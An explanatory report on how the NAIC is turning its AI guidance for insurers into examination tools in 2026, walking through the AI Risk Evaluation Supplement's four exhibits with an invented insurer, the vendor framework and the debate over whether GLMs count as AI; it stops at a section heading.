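# How US insurance regulators are turning AI guidance into examination tools: the NAIC's 2026 work on insurers' AI and third-party models

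## Who supervises insurers' AI in the United States, and what the August 2026 meeting did

State insurance regulators in the US set common standards through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). At its Summer National Meeting in Columbus, Ohio, NAIC groups considered two drafts about insurers' use of artificial intelligence between August 12 and 14, 2026. One is the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement (the Supplement), a set of optional questionnaires for regulators examining how an insurer uses and governs AI. The other (the vendor framework) is a plan for registering and reviewing the outside companies that sell data and models to insurers. It covers pricing and underwriting (deciding whom to insure and on what terms) in property and casualty insurance, such as car and home cover. The NAIC adopted neither draft at the meeting.

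On August 12, the Third-Party Data and Models Working Group, led by Jason Lapham of Colorado, heard from trade groups and vendors about the vendor framework, which had drawn eleven comment letters. The next day, the Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Working Group, led by Wisconsin's commissioner Nathan Houdek, heard a progress report on a twelve-state pilot of the Supplement and a talk on AI governance from the rating agency AM Best. On August 14, the committee above both groups, the Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee, voted unanimously to adopt their reports. The minutes, in the NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee* (2026), show that the committee accepted the groups' accounts of their own work rather than approving the two drafts, which the people giving those accounts described as unfinished.

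Houdek's group aimed to adopt the Supplement at the Fall National Meeting in November. Lapham also hoped to see the vendor framework adopted then, but told the group it would have to see how the work went over the next three or four months. Both drafts were still under revision at the end of August, when the AI group released version 5.0 of the Supplement.

### State regulators and their association

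The United States has no single national insurance supervisor. Congress left the regulation of insurance to the states in the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, and each state has an insurance department led by a commissioner (called a director or superintendent in some states). The department licenses insurers, reviews their prices, examines their books and conduct, and can penalize them. A company that sells policies in thirty states answers to thirty departments, each applying its own state's laws.

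These officials coordinate through the NAIC, which ThinkAdvisor's *NAIC Adopts Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2020) describes as a Kansas City, Missouri, group for the top insurance regulators of the states, the District of Columbia and the US territories. The NAIC cannot make law, but it can write texts for states to use: model laws, which bind nobody until a legislature enacts them; model bulletins, which a commissioner can issue to explain existing laws; and handbooks for examiners. It also runs shared computer systems, including the System for Electronic Rates and Forms Filing (SERFF), through which insurers send their prices and policy wording to state departments.

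States take up these texts unevenly and often change them, and they will do the same with anything the NAIC adopts on AI. In April 2026 Michael Peterson of Virginia told the H Committee that 28 jurisdictions had passed some version of the NAIC's model provision on reporting cyber incidents. The requirements differ enough that the NAIC is planning a single portal with one form to cover all the variations.

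State-led supervision also has critics in Washington. In September 2026 the NAIC defended it in a reply to Senator Elizabeth Warren, according to Claims Journal's *Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren* (2026), though that dispute concerned private credit and Wall Street's influence over insurers.

### How a draft moves through the NAIC

Working groups, at the bottom of the structure, do most of the drafting. Each brings together regulators from many states (39 were represented at the AI group's session on August 13), and a few of them write the text. The group then "exposes" the draft, or publishes it for comment, for a fixed period. Insurers, trade associations, vendors and consumer advocates send letters and speak at open meetings, and the drafters revise the text, sometimes through several rounds. Once the working group adopts a text, it goes to the parent committee.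 Major documents then go to the Executive Committee and the Plenary, which is the full membership.

Exposure periods vary. The vendor framework had 28 days, from July 8 to August 5. Another group under the H Committee was handling a revised model regulation on consumer privacy at the same time, and that draft had 60 days. For the Supplement, the timetable in the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026) gave version 5.0 a 30-day exposure in September and version 6.0 only 14 days in October, before a vote on version 7.0 in November.

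The vendor group met on April 9 and June 29 in closed "regulator-to-regulator" sessions, under a clause of the NAIC's open-meetings policy that covers discussion of specific companies, entities or individuals.

Fenwick's *Best Practices for Utilizing AI/ML Tools as NAIC Adopts the Model Bulletin* dates the first draft of the NAIC's guidance on insurers' use of AI (the Model Bulletin) to July 2023 and reports two rounds of revision over about four months. The H Committee adopted the text on December 1, 2023, and the Executive Committee and Plenary adopted it on December 4.

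InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators adopt AI bulletin for insurers after final debate over 'bias'* describes a last-minute argument in committee over the word "bias," which appeared in five places. Lindsey Klarkowski of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies, a trade group, objected that the word explicitly encouraged insurers to test models for bias and created an expectation that they would document controls for it. The objection failed, and under the text that the NAIC (2023) adopted, insurers' data practices should still include "bias analysis and minimization."

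### Four ways a regulator sees an insurer's models

A *market conduct examination* is a review of how an insurer treats consumers in sales, underwriting, rating and claims. It is the most formal of the "market conduct actions," which range from market analysis to examinations targeted at one company or practice. Consumer complaints can trigger an examination. An AI model becomes relevant when it contributed to how a policyholder was treated, for instance when software flagged a claim as suspicious and the insurer then refused to pay.

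A *financial examination* reviews an insurer's solvency, accounts, risks and controls. Its examiners are interested in models that could damage the insurer itself, such as those it uses to estimate the reserves it must hold for future claims, manage investments or arrange reinsurance (insurance that insurers buy for themselves). A model can matter to both kinds of examiner. Imsirovic, the AM Best speaker in Columbus, gave the example of a claims tool that begins as an operational problem, becomes a regulatory one if it leads the insurer to treat consumers inconsistently, and affects the accounts if its errors reach payments or reserves.

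In *financial analysis*, department staff monitor insurers between examinations, largely by reviewing documents the insurers file. Two kinds of filing can be relevant to AI. Insurers report each year on their corporate governance, and the NAIC takes the position in the Model Bulletin that this duty covers the governance of AI that supports decisions affecting consumers. Larger insurers also prepare an Own Risk and Solvency Assessment, in which they assess the risks they face and the capital they hold against them.

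The NAIC publishes a handbook for each of these three kinds of review: the Market Regulation Handbook, the Financial Condition Examiners Handbook and the Financial Analysis Handbook. Examiners take their procedures and many of their definitions from these handbooks, and the Supplement does not change that. In version 5.0, the NAIC (2026) tells regulators to keep treating the existing resources as authoritative and leaves decisions such as which companies to question to the handbooks. Two important terms in the questionnaires come from the Financial Condition Examiners Handbook. Materiality is the dollar amount above which an examiner's view of the insurer's financial position would change. Inherent risk is the risk before accounting for any controls.

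The drafters also give an example of how the handbooks and the Supplement fit together. A regulator examining an insurer's claims practices sends the first questionnaire and learns from the answers that the company's AI falls outside the scope of the examination. The regulator can then stop using the Supplement and finish the examination with the Market Regulation Handbook.

*Rate and form filing* starts with the insurer, which submits its rates and policy wording, with supporting material, for the department to check against state law. Under the NAIC's model rating law, property and casualty rates must not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory, whatever method produced them. Regulators have long reviewed statistical models in these filings. Houdek told the AI group in July that insurers had for decades set rates using generalized linear models (GLMs), which link chosen factors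 to an expected outcome through a fixed formula. Houdek said a robust framework already existed for reviewing GLMs in ratemaking, but that it does not fully address insurers' use of them in other operations.

A regulator can also have an insurer's complete filing and still lack the information needed to judge the model behind it. Michael McKenney of Pennsylvania, a state with about 7,000 property and casualty rate filings, said in Columbus that insurers themselves do not see their vendors' data sets and model details. The vendor framework is meant to let regulators get that information directly from the vendor.

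The Supplement is for market conduct and financial work, and it does not list rate filing among the reviews it supplements. This division makes some sense, because a department routinely receives rating models but may never learn of a model that sorts claims or selects customers for a marketing campaign unless it asks.

### The 2020 Principles

The NAIC adopted its first common statement on AI, a set of principles, on August 14, 2020. The law firm Simpson Thacher's summary, *NAIC Adopts Guiding Principles On Insurers’ Use Of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), reports that the vote was unanimous and calls the principles "aspirational guideposts" rather than binding rules. The principles cover fairness and ethical use, accountability, compliance with the law, transparency, and systems that are safe, secure and robust.

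One passage in the principles went beyond general good intentions. According to Faegre Drinker's *NAIC Adopts Principles for Artificial Intelligence* (2020), it says insurers should take proactive steps to avoid proxy discrimination against protected classes, monitor their AI systems, and remedy harmful unintended consequences. Proxy discrimination is the use of a factor that looks neutral but stands in for a characteristic such as race. ThinkAdvisor reported that the passage arose from regulators' and consumer representatives' fear that insurers could use AI to hide discrimination that was already illegal. However, the principles gave insurers no procedure to follow and examiners nothing specific to request.

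### The 2023 Model Bulletin

The Model Bulletin is much more concrete. It is a template for a letter from a state insurance department to every insurer licensed in the state, with blanks for the department's name and the state's statutes. It creates no new offense. It is based on existing laws on unfair trade practices, unfair claims settlement, corporate governance disclosure, property and casualty rating, and market conduct surveillance, and it says those laws apply to a decision whether a person or a machine made it. Kathleen Birrane, then Maryland's commissioner and chair of the H Committee, called it "an interpretive bulletin" for each state to consider.

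The bulletin centers on the AIS Program, a written program for the responsible use of AI systems that make or support decisions in regulated insurance practices. Every insurer in the state should have one. It should cover the whole insurance business, from product design and marketing to claims and fraud detection, and the whole life of a system, from design to retirement. The program is meant to reduce the risk of an "Adverse Consumer Outcome," a decision that harms a consumer in a way that violates the standards the department enforces, so a high but lawful premium does not count.

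Senior managers who answer to the board or a board committee should be responsible for the program. The insurer should consider setting out who may approve a system, who checks it independently, how to escalate problems and how to train staff. It should also notify consumers that it uses AI systems.

The bulletin's most technical section covers risk management and internal controls. An insurer should have a process for approving the systems it builds or buys, and should track the sources and quality of its data. It should also keep an inventory of its predictive models, which use patterns in past data to forecast outcomes, document them in detail, and validate them. One validation method in the bulletin is to compare a model's performance on unseen data during development with its performance after launch. A gap between the two can reveal model drift, a decline in performance that occurs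 when current conditions no longer resemble the training data.

The insurer should carry out due diligence on third-party systems and data and, "where appropriate and available," write contracts that give it audit rights and require the vendor to cooperate with regulators. That qualification weakens the contract requirement considerably, since a small insurer may have little leverage over a large vendor. The program should also include internal audit, though the NAIC gave it no separate section.

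An insurer's controls should match its own assessment of the risk its AI poses to consumers, based on five factors: the nature of the decision, the type and degree of potential harm, the extent of human involvement in the final decision, how well the insurer can explain the outcome to the consumer, and how far it relies on third parties. The bulletin uses "should" throughout. An insurer may also build the program into its existing risk management or base it on an outside standard, such as the AI risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Sullivan & Cromwell's *NAIC Model Bulletin on Use of AI by Insurers* describes the result as "principles-based standards," which seems right, since two insurers with similar models could write very different programs and both comply with the bulletin.

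The last part of the bulletin describes what insurers can expect in an investigation or market conduct action. A regulator may ask for the written AIS Program, evidence that the insurer adopted it, a list of any AI the program leaves out, and an explanation of how the insurer fitted the program to its own risks. The regulator may also ask about policies, training materials, data controls, the measurements or thresholds the insurer uses to validate and oversee its models, and a specific model and its outcomes. Insurers can face these questions "regardless of the existence or scope" of a written program.

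### Where the Model Bulletin is in force

The bulletin takes effect in a state only when that state issues it. At the AI group's meeting on June 1, 2026, the lawyer Fred Karlinsky of Greenberg Traurig said 25 states had done so. The NAIC's own list (2026), current to May 1, has 25 jurisdictions, made up of 24 states and the District of Columbia. Four more states, California, Colorado, New York and Texas, have their own insurance-specific rules or guidance. The other 22 states have neither.

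Of the 25 jurisdictions on the list, 21 adopted the bulletin in 2024, starting with Alaska on February 1. Four followed in 2025, ending with Hawaii in December, and the list shows none in the first four months of 2026. The adopted text may differ between jurisdictions. Hilton (2026), in *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails*, reported an NAIC representative's estimate that about half the states had adopted the bulletin "in full or in part."

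Wisconsin's Office of the Commissioner of Insurance, for example, adopted the NAIC's bulletin by issuing its own version on March 18, 2025. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Insurance* (2025) cites the Wisconsin statute on unfair marketing practices where the NAIC's template has a blank for the state's law on unfair trade practices. The surrounding paragraphs on the 2020 Principles follow the NAIC's wording almost exactly.

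A state does not need the bulletin to examine an insurer's AI. Florida and Louisiana are not on the NAIC's list, but both are among the twelve states testing the Supplement.

### What examiners still lacked

The Model Bulletin gives an insurer's compliance department a workable outline, but it is less useful to an examiner. The documents it names are only examples, and it doesn't specify which systems to ask about first, how the insurer should count them, what makes one risky enough for a closer look, or what form the answers should take. Each state insurance department has to settle those points for itself. One state might ask for a list of every model while another asks only for the written program, and the answers would be hard to compare even if they came from the same company.

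The bulletin also focuses mostly on preventing harm to consumers, which is the purpose of an AIS Program. It offers little guidance to a financial examiner who wants to know whether a faulty model could distort an insurer's reserves. When the H Committee gave the AI working group the task that led to the Supplement, it asked for tools to help regulators identify and assess both financial and consumer risks on an ongoing basis. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026), a trade-press account of the Columbus session, describes the draft as a common way to gather evidence and stresses that it is not a certification, a rating system, or a new insurance law.

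## What the Supplement asks an insurer, exhibit by exhibit

The Supplement supplies many of those missing details through four questionnaires, which the NAIC calls exhibits. Exhibit A covers how much AI an insurer has and in which parts of the business. Exhibit B covers how the insurer governs it, Exhibit C covers individual high-risk models in detail, and Exhibit D covers the data those models use. The NAIC tells regulators to cut down the questions when an examination has a narrow scope, and to cite both their legal authority for asking and the laws that keep the answers confidential.

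Version 5.0 of the NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement* was open for comment until September 29, according to Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026), so the final wording and numbering may differ.

An earlier draft, in the NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026), had a table that matched the exhibits to an examiner's purpose. It listed all four exhibits for identifying harm to consumers, Exhibit B for complaint handling, Exhibits B and C for judging how robust an insurer's controls are, and only Exhibit D for finding which types of data each part of the business used. Version 5.0 has no such table, but each exhibit still serves much the same purposes.

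### Exhibit A: counting systems and models

Exhibit A has two parts, a table of counts and a list of documents to send. The table has thirteen rows, one for each area of the business. Eleven cover marketing, premium quotes, underwriting, ratemaking, claims, customer service, fraud, investment, reserves, triage after catastrophes, and reinsurance. Another covers health insurers' decisions on whether to approve a treatment, and the last covers any other practice that could affect consumers directly or the insurer's finances materially.

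In each row, the insurer first enters how many AI systems it has in use and how many it introduced in a recent period, whose length in months the regulator chooses. The next six columns are for AI models. A system is the whole application that produces an output, such as a prediction or text, while a model is a component within it that learns from data. One system can contain several models, so the two sets of numbers may differ.

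Three of the model columns are for models with direct consumer impact, and three are for models with material financial impact. Within each group, the insurer separately counts generalized linear models (GLMs), generative or agentic models, and all other models. Including GLMs is contentious. Generative models produce content such as text or images. Agentic AI pursues a goal over several steps and acts without human input at each one. Staff explained in their summary of changes to the NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* that a regulator who sees that a company uses only one type of AI may be able to shorten the rest of the inquiry. In a final column, the insurer briefly describes its use cases, meaning what the AI does.

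A model has direct consumer impact if it makes or advises on decisions and its output could determine the outcome for a consumer, such as eligibility, the premium, or the payment of a claim. To apply this test, an insurer has to place each model in one of the NAIC's three categories: automation, where no human intervenes; augmentation, where the AI suggests an answer to a human; or support, where the AI provides information without suggesting a decision. Only automation and augmentation count as direct consumer impact.

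As a result, a tool that summarizes claim files for adjusters stays out of the consumer columns as long as it makes no recommendations. An adjuster could still underpay a claim because the summary left out an important fact. Such tools are not unusual. According to the NAIC minutes, Imsirovic of AM Best said at the August meeting that claims summaries are one of the uses insurers describe to the rating agency.

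The financial columns require a dollar threshold for materiality. The regulator can set one or let the insurer use its own, provided the insurer discloses it.

Some of the rows overlap. The definitions at the end of version 5.0 list fraud detection and claim reserving as examples of claims work, but fraud and reserves also have their own rows. Two insurers with identical models could therefore report different totals for claims. An examiner comparing them would have to ask where each one put its fraud and reserving models.

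In the second part of Exhibit A, the regulator asks for three sets of information. The insurer should explain how it calculated materiality, document how it assesses the risks of its AI, and supply an inventory of its models in the business areas under examination. For each model, the inventory should give:

1. the model's name
2. how the insurer uses it
3. the broader use case it belongs to
4. the business area
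5. its level of inherent risk, according to the insurer's own assessment
6. its impact on consumers
7. its financial impact

An insurer that follows the Model Bulletin should already have much of this information, because the bulletin calls for an inventory of predictive models. If the insurer keeps an inventory of its AI systems, it may offer to submit that in place of Exhibit A. The item on inherent risk could cause some confusion. The Supplement defines the term as the risk of economic loss or inaccurate financial reporting before controls. That definition doesn't mention harm to consumers, but the insurer has to give an inherent risk level for every model in the inventory, including those that mainly affect policyholders.

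An invented example shows how the table works. Millbrook Auto, a fictional insurer, has four AI systems in claims:

- **A photo estimator**, which it bought from a vendor. One model recognizes damaged parts in a policyholder's photographs, and a GLM turns the list of parts into a repair cost.
- **An injury tool**, which suggests a settlement range to adjusters.
- **A summary writer**, which condenses claim files.
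- **An assignment tool**, which distributes claims among adjusters.

Millbrook introduced the photo estimator and the summary writer within the past twelve months, the period the regulator chose. The company uses its own materiality threshold of $5 million and fills in the claims row as follows.

| Column in Exhibit A | Millbrook's entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| AI systems in use | 4 |
| AI systems introduced in the past 12 months | 2 |
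| Direct consumer impact: GLMs | 1 |
| Direct consumer impact: generative or agentic models | 0 |
| Direct consumer impact: other models | 2 |
| Material financial impact: GLMs | 1 |
| Material financial impact: generative or agentic models | 0 |
| Material financial impact: other models | 0 |
| Use cases | Estimate repairs from photos; suggest injury settlements; summarize files; assign adjusters |

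Only three of Millbrook's five claims models appear in the consumer columns. Millbrook leaves out the summary writer's model because it only supplies information, and the assignment model because it directs internal work without deciding anything about a claim. The repair-cost GLM appears in both groups. Millbrook expects it to price 60,000 repairs a year, so an average error of $100 would total $6 million, above the threshold.

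An examiner could question why Millbrook did not count the model that recognizes damaged parts as financially material, since it feeds the repair-cost model and a part that it misses will make the payment wrong. Millbrook also compared its threshold with the possible error in a year rather than with the total amount of the payments. The Supplement does not specify which figure to use, so the examiner would learn of that choice from the explanation of materiality in the second part of the exhibit.

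### When the regulator stops, narrows the inquiry or goes on

The NAIC suggests that regulators start with Exhibit A and use the answers to decide whether they need the other three. A regulator can stop there if the insurer uses little AI, if the inherent risk is low, or if the AI is unrelated to the subject of the examination. Regulators go further to examine AI that could lead to an Adverse Consumer Outcome or do material financial damage. The Supplement sets no number of models that triggers Exhibit B and no risk level at which the inquiry has to end, so regulators have to use their judgment.

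A regulator can also narrow the inquiry to one business area, one type of model, or a few entries in the inventory. During the twelve-state pilot, companies often received several parts of the Supplement together because the states were testing the whole document. NAIC staff expect that companies may face more limited inquiries in practice. The pilot states planned to spend more time on high-risk systems than on low-risk back-office ones, according to the NAIC's February project summary.

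An insurer that operates in many states could receive the same questions many times. If it has already given the information to any state's insurance department, it should tell the regulator, who may choose to accept the earlier answer if it is still current and applicable. The Supplement sets no age limit for earlier answers. An insurer's arrangements for reporting to its board might stay the same for several years, but its counts in Exhibit A change whenever it introduces or retires a system.

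Insurers may also find it hard to reuse answers because the questions will vary. Houdek told the AI group in August that each pilot state could modify or add questions to meet its own needs. If one state asks about all models and another asks only about those introduced in the past six months, the insurer cannot send both the same answer. Version 5.0 also does not set up a shared archive, so a regulator may depend on the insurer to mention an earlier submission.

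In the invented case, Millbrook's regulator has begun a targeted market conduct examination because policyholders complained about low repair estimates. The examiner first asks only for the claims row of Exhibit A, which shows that Millbrook recently introduced a system with direct consumer impact. The examiner therefore asks for inventory entries for the two models in the photo estimator, but not for the injury tool, because the complaints don't involve it. Millbrook replies that it completed the checklist version of Exhibit B for another state in May and has not changed its AIS Program since. The examiner accepts those answers.

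### Exhibit B: a narrative or a checklist

Exhibit B covers the AIS Program. The regulator can choose either a checklist or a version that the insurer answers in prose. Market conduct and financial examiners may both need the insurer's policies on AI, and the NAIC tells them to coordinate their access to the relevant parts.

The narrative version has five numbered questions, most with several follow-ups. The insurer first provides the program itself and names the role that maintains it. It then describes what it reports to the board and how often, who is responsible for governance, and how it checks whether the program and the individual models are working. It also explains how AI figures in its enterprise risk management and its Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA). Another follow-up covers autonomy and reversibility, which an insurer might answer by explaining how much a system can do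 without a person and whether staff can undo the result.

The next questions are about how the insurer uses AI where it has a material financial impact or a direct consumer impact, or where it affects the financial statements or the insurer's assessment of its own risks and controls. For systems with direct consumer impact, the insurer should state at least whether a human is in the loop, whether the system handles a high volume of transactions, how the company finds and resolves errors, and whether it reduced staff as part of introducing the system. The Supplement does not explain the question about staff. One good reason to ask would be that a company with fewer experienced employees may be less likely to notice when the software is wrong.

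The insurer then describes how it validates and tests its AI, and how often. For systems it built itself, it should state whether the testers were independent of the developers. The matching item on vendor systems omits this question. The insurer also describes how it keeps models that make or recommend decisions explainable. Finally, it covers AI that outside professionals use on its behalf. These professionals include actuaries, auditors, claims firms and managing general agents, which the insurer authorizes to underwrite for it.

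The checklist is not really a list of boxes to tick. After questions about when the insurer adopted a written AIS Program, how often it reviews the program, and what part the board or management plays, there are sixteen topics. For each one, the insurer gives the name of a document and the page number where its procedure appears. If the program does not cover the topic, the insurer describes what it does in a second column. The topics include:

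- the inherent risks of AI, including unfair trade practices
- compliance with state and federal law
- the privacy of consumer data
- whether a system is suitable for its intended use
- ORSA and financial reporting
- staff training and prohibited uses
- consumer complaints about AI, and notices telling consumers that the insurer uses it
- the purchase, testing and monitoring of vendors' systems

NAIC staff added the page numbers so that regulators could connect each answer to the documents an insurer provides. An examiner can open the document and see whether the procedure is there. In the narrative version, an insurer could describe governance that goes well beyond its written policies, and an examiner would have to compare the two to find out. A correct page reference still shows only that the insurer wrote a procedure down, so examiners need other evidence that employees follow it.

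The choice of version also affects what a regulator learns. The checklist has no question about staffing reductions, transaction volume or the independence of model testers. The narrative does not specifically cover complaints, consumer notices or staff training. A regulator who wants all of this can send both versions or move questions from one to the other.

Neither the narrative version nor the checklist creates a new requirement for an AIS Program, and both include a statement to that effect. An insurer with no procedure for tracking complaints about AI does not violate the Supplement, though a regulator may well ask how it learns of harm to consumers. The checklist's statement refers to "AI Systems Governance Risk Assessments," which is close to the name of Exhibit B in the February draft. The NAIC presumably meant to change this to "AIS Program," as it did in the narrative.

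Millbrook's May checklist doesn't explain how people work with the photo estimator, so the examiner sends only the narrative question on direct consumer impact. Millbrook answers that an adjuster approves every estimate. It also discloses that it cut the approval team from 30 people to 10 when it introduced the system. At 60,000 estimates a year, each of the 10 would have to approve about 24 every working day, so the examiner has reason to ask how closely they look at each one.

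### Exhibit C: fifteen fields on one model

Exhibit C covers models already in use that could cause an Adverse Consumer Outcome or materially affect consumers, the insurer's finances or its financial reporting. The insurer sets the criteria for high risk, which is another point of dispute. The regulator chooses which models to ask about, and the examiner can use the inventory and the risk assessment from Exhibit A to select them. One field is for the insurer's own rating of the model, and the suggested answers are "high, moderate, low", so an examiner can presumably also ask about models rated below high.

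The table below gives all fifteen fields, with Millbrook's invented answers for its repair-cost GLM. The last column lists records an examiner could use to check each answer, and is not part of Exhibit C.

| Field | Millbrook's answer (invented) | A record to check it against |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name and version | RepairCost 3.2 | Vendor's release notes |
| 2. Use cases and purpose | Turns a list of damaged parts into a repair estimate | Claims manual |
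| 3. Type of model | GLM | Technical documentation |
| 4. Implementation date | February 2, 2026 | Internal approval to launch |
| 5. Who developed it | An outside vendor, which Millbrook names | Contract |
| 6. Purchase, and ability to modify | Bought ready-made; Millbrook can change labor rates but not the formula | Contract and user guide |
| 7. Risk classification | High | Millbrook's risk assessment |
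| 8. Risks to consumers | A low estimate could leave a policyholder short of the repair cost | Complaint log |
| 9. Limitations | Unsuitable for hidden structural damage | Sample of claims with such damage |
| 10. Automate, augment or support | Augment: an adjuster approves the amount | Log of estimates that adjusters changed |
| 11. Testing, validation and monitoring | Compared estimates with final repair bills before launch and compares them every quarter | Validation and quarterly reports |
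| 12. Date of last test | June 30, 2026 | The report for that quarter |
| 13. Effect on financial statements, risk assessment or controls | Affects claim payments; possible error of $6 million a year | Materiality calculation |
| 14. Review for compliance with the law | Compliance staff reviewed it before launch | Record of the review |
| 15. Regulatory actions over the model | None | Regulators' own records |

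The first six answers are mostly facts that an examiner can confirm from a contract or a technical document. Millbrook's high-risk rating of the model and its description of what could go wrong are judgments. An examiner can ask to see the reasoning but has no official scale to compare it with. The limitations can be checked, but not from documents alone. Millbrook can truthfully state that the model is unsuitable for hidden damage while its adjusters still use it for that, and the examiner would find out only by looking at claims.

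Field 10 matters to the rest of the inquiry because Millbrook describes the model as augmenting a human decision, and the records may or may not support that. If adjusters change a fair number of estimates, they are evidently reviewing them, but if they approve nearly all of them within seconds, the model is making the decision in practice. The model would go in the same column of Exhibit A either way, since automation and augmentation both count as direct consumer impact, but the examiner would see the risk very differently.

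Field 11 is probably the most important. In a single box, the insurer should discuss how it validated the model before launch, how it monitors performance, and how it tests the outputs. The examples given include model drift, accuracy, unfair trade practices and unfair discrimination. Because these are only examples, an insurer can write a full answer about one and omit the rest. Millbrook writes about accuracy but not discrimination, so the examiner has to ask whether it tested for discrimination.

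The last field covers fines and formal orders. It also covers investigations, informal agreements, voluntary compliance plans and monitoring by a third party, to the extent that the law allows the insurer to disclose them. An examiner could learn from it that another state has already questioned the same model. But the field covers only actions against the insurer filling it in, so Millbrook could answer "none" even if a regulator had penalized a different company for using the same vendor's model.

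### Exhibit D: the data behind the model

In Exhibit D, the insurer describes the data that went into one or more models. The form lists 25 types of data alphabetically, except for a final row for other data. The types fall into six broad groups.

| Group | Types of data in Exhibit D |
|---|---|
| Personal characteristics and circumstances | Age, gender and ethnicity or race (one row); education; household composition; income; job history; personal financial information; criminal convictions unrelated to driving; medical data; accommodations or policy modifications that a person requested or received |
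| Behavior | Driving behavior; telematics (data from devices that record how a person drives); online social media |
| Location and environment | Aerial imagery; crime statistics; geocoding (address, ZIP code and similar); demographics by area; natural catastrophe hazard; weather |
| Analysis of recordings and images | Facial or body recognition; image or video analysis; voice analysis |
| Insurance and vehicle records | Insurance or other risk scores; loss experience; vehicle-specific data |
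| Other | Non-traditional data that the regulator specifies |

For each type of data it used, the insurer explains how the model uses the data and whether the data came from inside the company or from a vendor, which the insurer must name. It leaves the other rows blank. The regulator can remove rows that do not suit the line of business. When NAIC staff explained this option, they mentioned that the form includes ethnicity and race. Age, gender and race share a row, so an auto insurer that uses only age must say so in its explanation.

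Some of the rows could help an examiner look for proxy discrimination, since an insurer with no data on race might still use demographics by area or education level. But the form shows only that those data went into the model. Finding out whether they produced unfair results would require testing the model's outputs, and insurers report such tests in field 11 of Exhibit C.

When an insurer uses one form for several models, it lists them at the top and describes the data for all of them together. Version 5.0 dropped a column in which the insurer would have named the models that use each type of data. If the insurer lists three models and fills in the row for income, the examiner may not know which of them use it. An examiner can avoid this problem by asking for a separate form for each high-risk model, as Millbrook's examiner does.

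Millbrook fills in four rows for its repair-cost model. Under image analysis, it describes the list of damaged parts that the photo model produces. Under vehicle-specific data, it enters the make, model and year, which the vendor looks up from the vehicle identification number. Under loss experience, it lists the repair bills that the vendor used to build the model and Millbrook's own past bills, which it used for testing. Under geocoding, it explains that the model uses the policyholder's ZIP code to choose a local labor rate, which the vendor supplies.

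The other 21 rows are blank. The NAIC instructs insurers to leave a row blank if they did not use that data in developing the model, but Millbrook did not develop this one and has never seen all of the vendor's data. A blank in the row for demographics by area could mean that the vendor didn't use such data or that Millbrook doesn't know. The examiner asks for a data dictionary, which defines each field in a data set. The NAIC suggests this as a possible follow-up, but Millbrook has to request it from the vendor. McKenney's point in Columbus, that insurers do not see the details of their vendors' models, applies to claims as much as to pricing. But the vendor framework does not cover claims, so the examiner could not use it to go directly to this vendor.

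### From answers to findings

By this stage the examiner knows that the model uses ZIP codes and that Millbrook has not mentioned any test for unfair discrimination. Policyholders have also complained about low estimates, and a small team approves a large number of them. None of this proves that Millbrook underpaid anybody, but it helps the examiner decide where to look.

The NAIC intends regulators to consider the answers when they identify an insurer's inherent risks, and to use them in deciding the "nature, timing and extent" of any further work. In Millbrook's case, the examiner returns to the Market Regulation Handbook and draws a sample of closed claims. The examiner can then compare the estimates with the final repair bills in each ZIP code to see whether policyholders in some places received too little for the same damage. If they did, the examiner would judge Millbrook's conduct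 under the state's law on claims settlement or unfair trade practices.

An insurer does not receive a score or a pass mark, and it cannot present completed exhibits as a certificate that its AI is sound. Without a common scale, two examiners could read the same answers and disagree about whether to continue. But to set a pass mark, the NAIC would have had to decide how much testing is enough for models as different as a chatbot and a reserving formula, and it has not attempted that.

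Examiners rely most on the insurer's own account at the beginning. An examiner can check what Millbrook wrote about its repair-cost model against contracts, reports and claim files because Millbrook listed the model. If an insurer does not regard some software as AI, that software never enters the counts or the inventory, and the examiner has no reason to ask about it in Exhibits C and D. A low risk rating can have a similar effect, although the model still appears in the inventory, where an examiner can notice it and request more information. To look for missing systems, an examiner could compare the inventory with the insurer's vendor contracts and software payments. Version 5.0 does not list either among the documents to request, but the regulator can add them.

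## Which models count, and who decides that one is high-risk

An insurer fills in Exhibit A by applying the NAIC's definitions to its own software, so the definitions determine much of what an examiner sees. Regulators and outside commenters have argued repeatedly about whether generalized linear models (GLMs) count as AI. If they do, then many car insurers have been using AI for decades. A second dispute is over who decides which of the listed models are risky enough to examine closely.

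### How a GLM sets a price

A GLM estimates an outcome, such as the cost of insuring a driver, from a set of factors. With two factors, the formula is:

g(μ) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂

Here μ is the expected outcome, and x₁ and x₂ are the factors. The coefficients, β, set the starting level and the effect of each factor. The link function, g, connects the sum on the right to the outcome on the left. Insurers often use a logarithm for g because adding the logarithms of numbers is equivalent to multiplying the numbers, so each coefficient becomes a multiplier on a base price.

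Suppose, as an invented example, that a car insurer has a base premium of $600. It multiplies this by 1.25 for drivers under 25 and by 0.90 for drivers with a clean record. A 22-year-old with a clean record pays:

$600 × 1.25 × 0.90 = $675

An analyst at the company chose the two factors and decided that they should multiply. The analyst's software then calculated 1.25 as the value that best fit the data on past claims. Because people set a GLM's structure but its numbers come from data, each side of the dispute can cite the part that supports its position.

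With a decision tree, the analyst picks an algorithm and lets it determine the structure too. The algorithm splits past policyholders into smaller and smaller groups, choosing the splits that best separate drivers who cost the insurer more from those who cost less. In the same example, the finished tree might give the clean-record discount only to drivers over 25, since younger drivers have had less time to have an accident. The 22-year-old would then pay $750. An analyst could write that exception into a GLM, but would have to think of it first.

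A pricing model is built to answer one specific question, while generative AI, such as a large language model, creates new text and can produce different outputs from the same prompt.

The boundary around GLMs is also somewhat unclear. The NAIC's *Appendix B-RGLM* (2024) covers "regularized" GLMs, which add a penalty for complexity when the software fits the model. In one version, the lasso, the penalty can shrink a coefficient to zero and so remove a factor the analyst had included. The NAIC (2024) also describes generalized additive models as an extension of GLMs. These can fit a curve where an ordinary GLM would fit a straight line. In both cases, the data determine part of the model's structure. The definition of a GLM in version 5.0 mentions neither type, and an insurer has to decide whether to report them in Exhibit A's GLM columns or under "other."

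### The July panel

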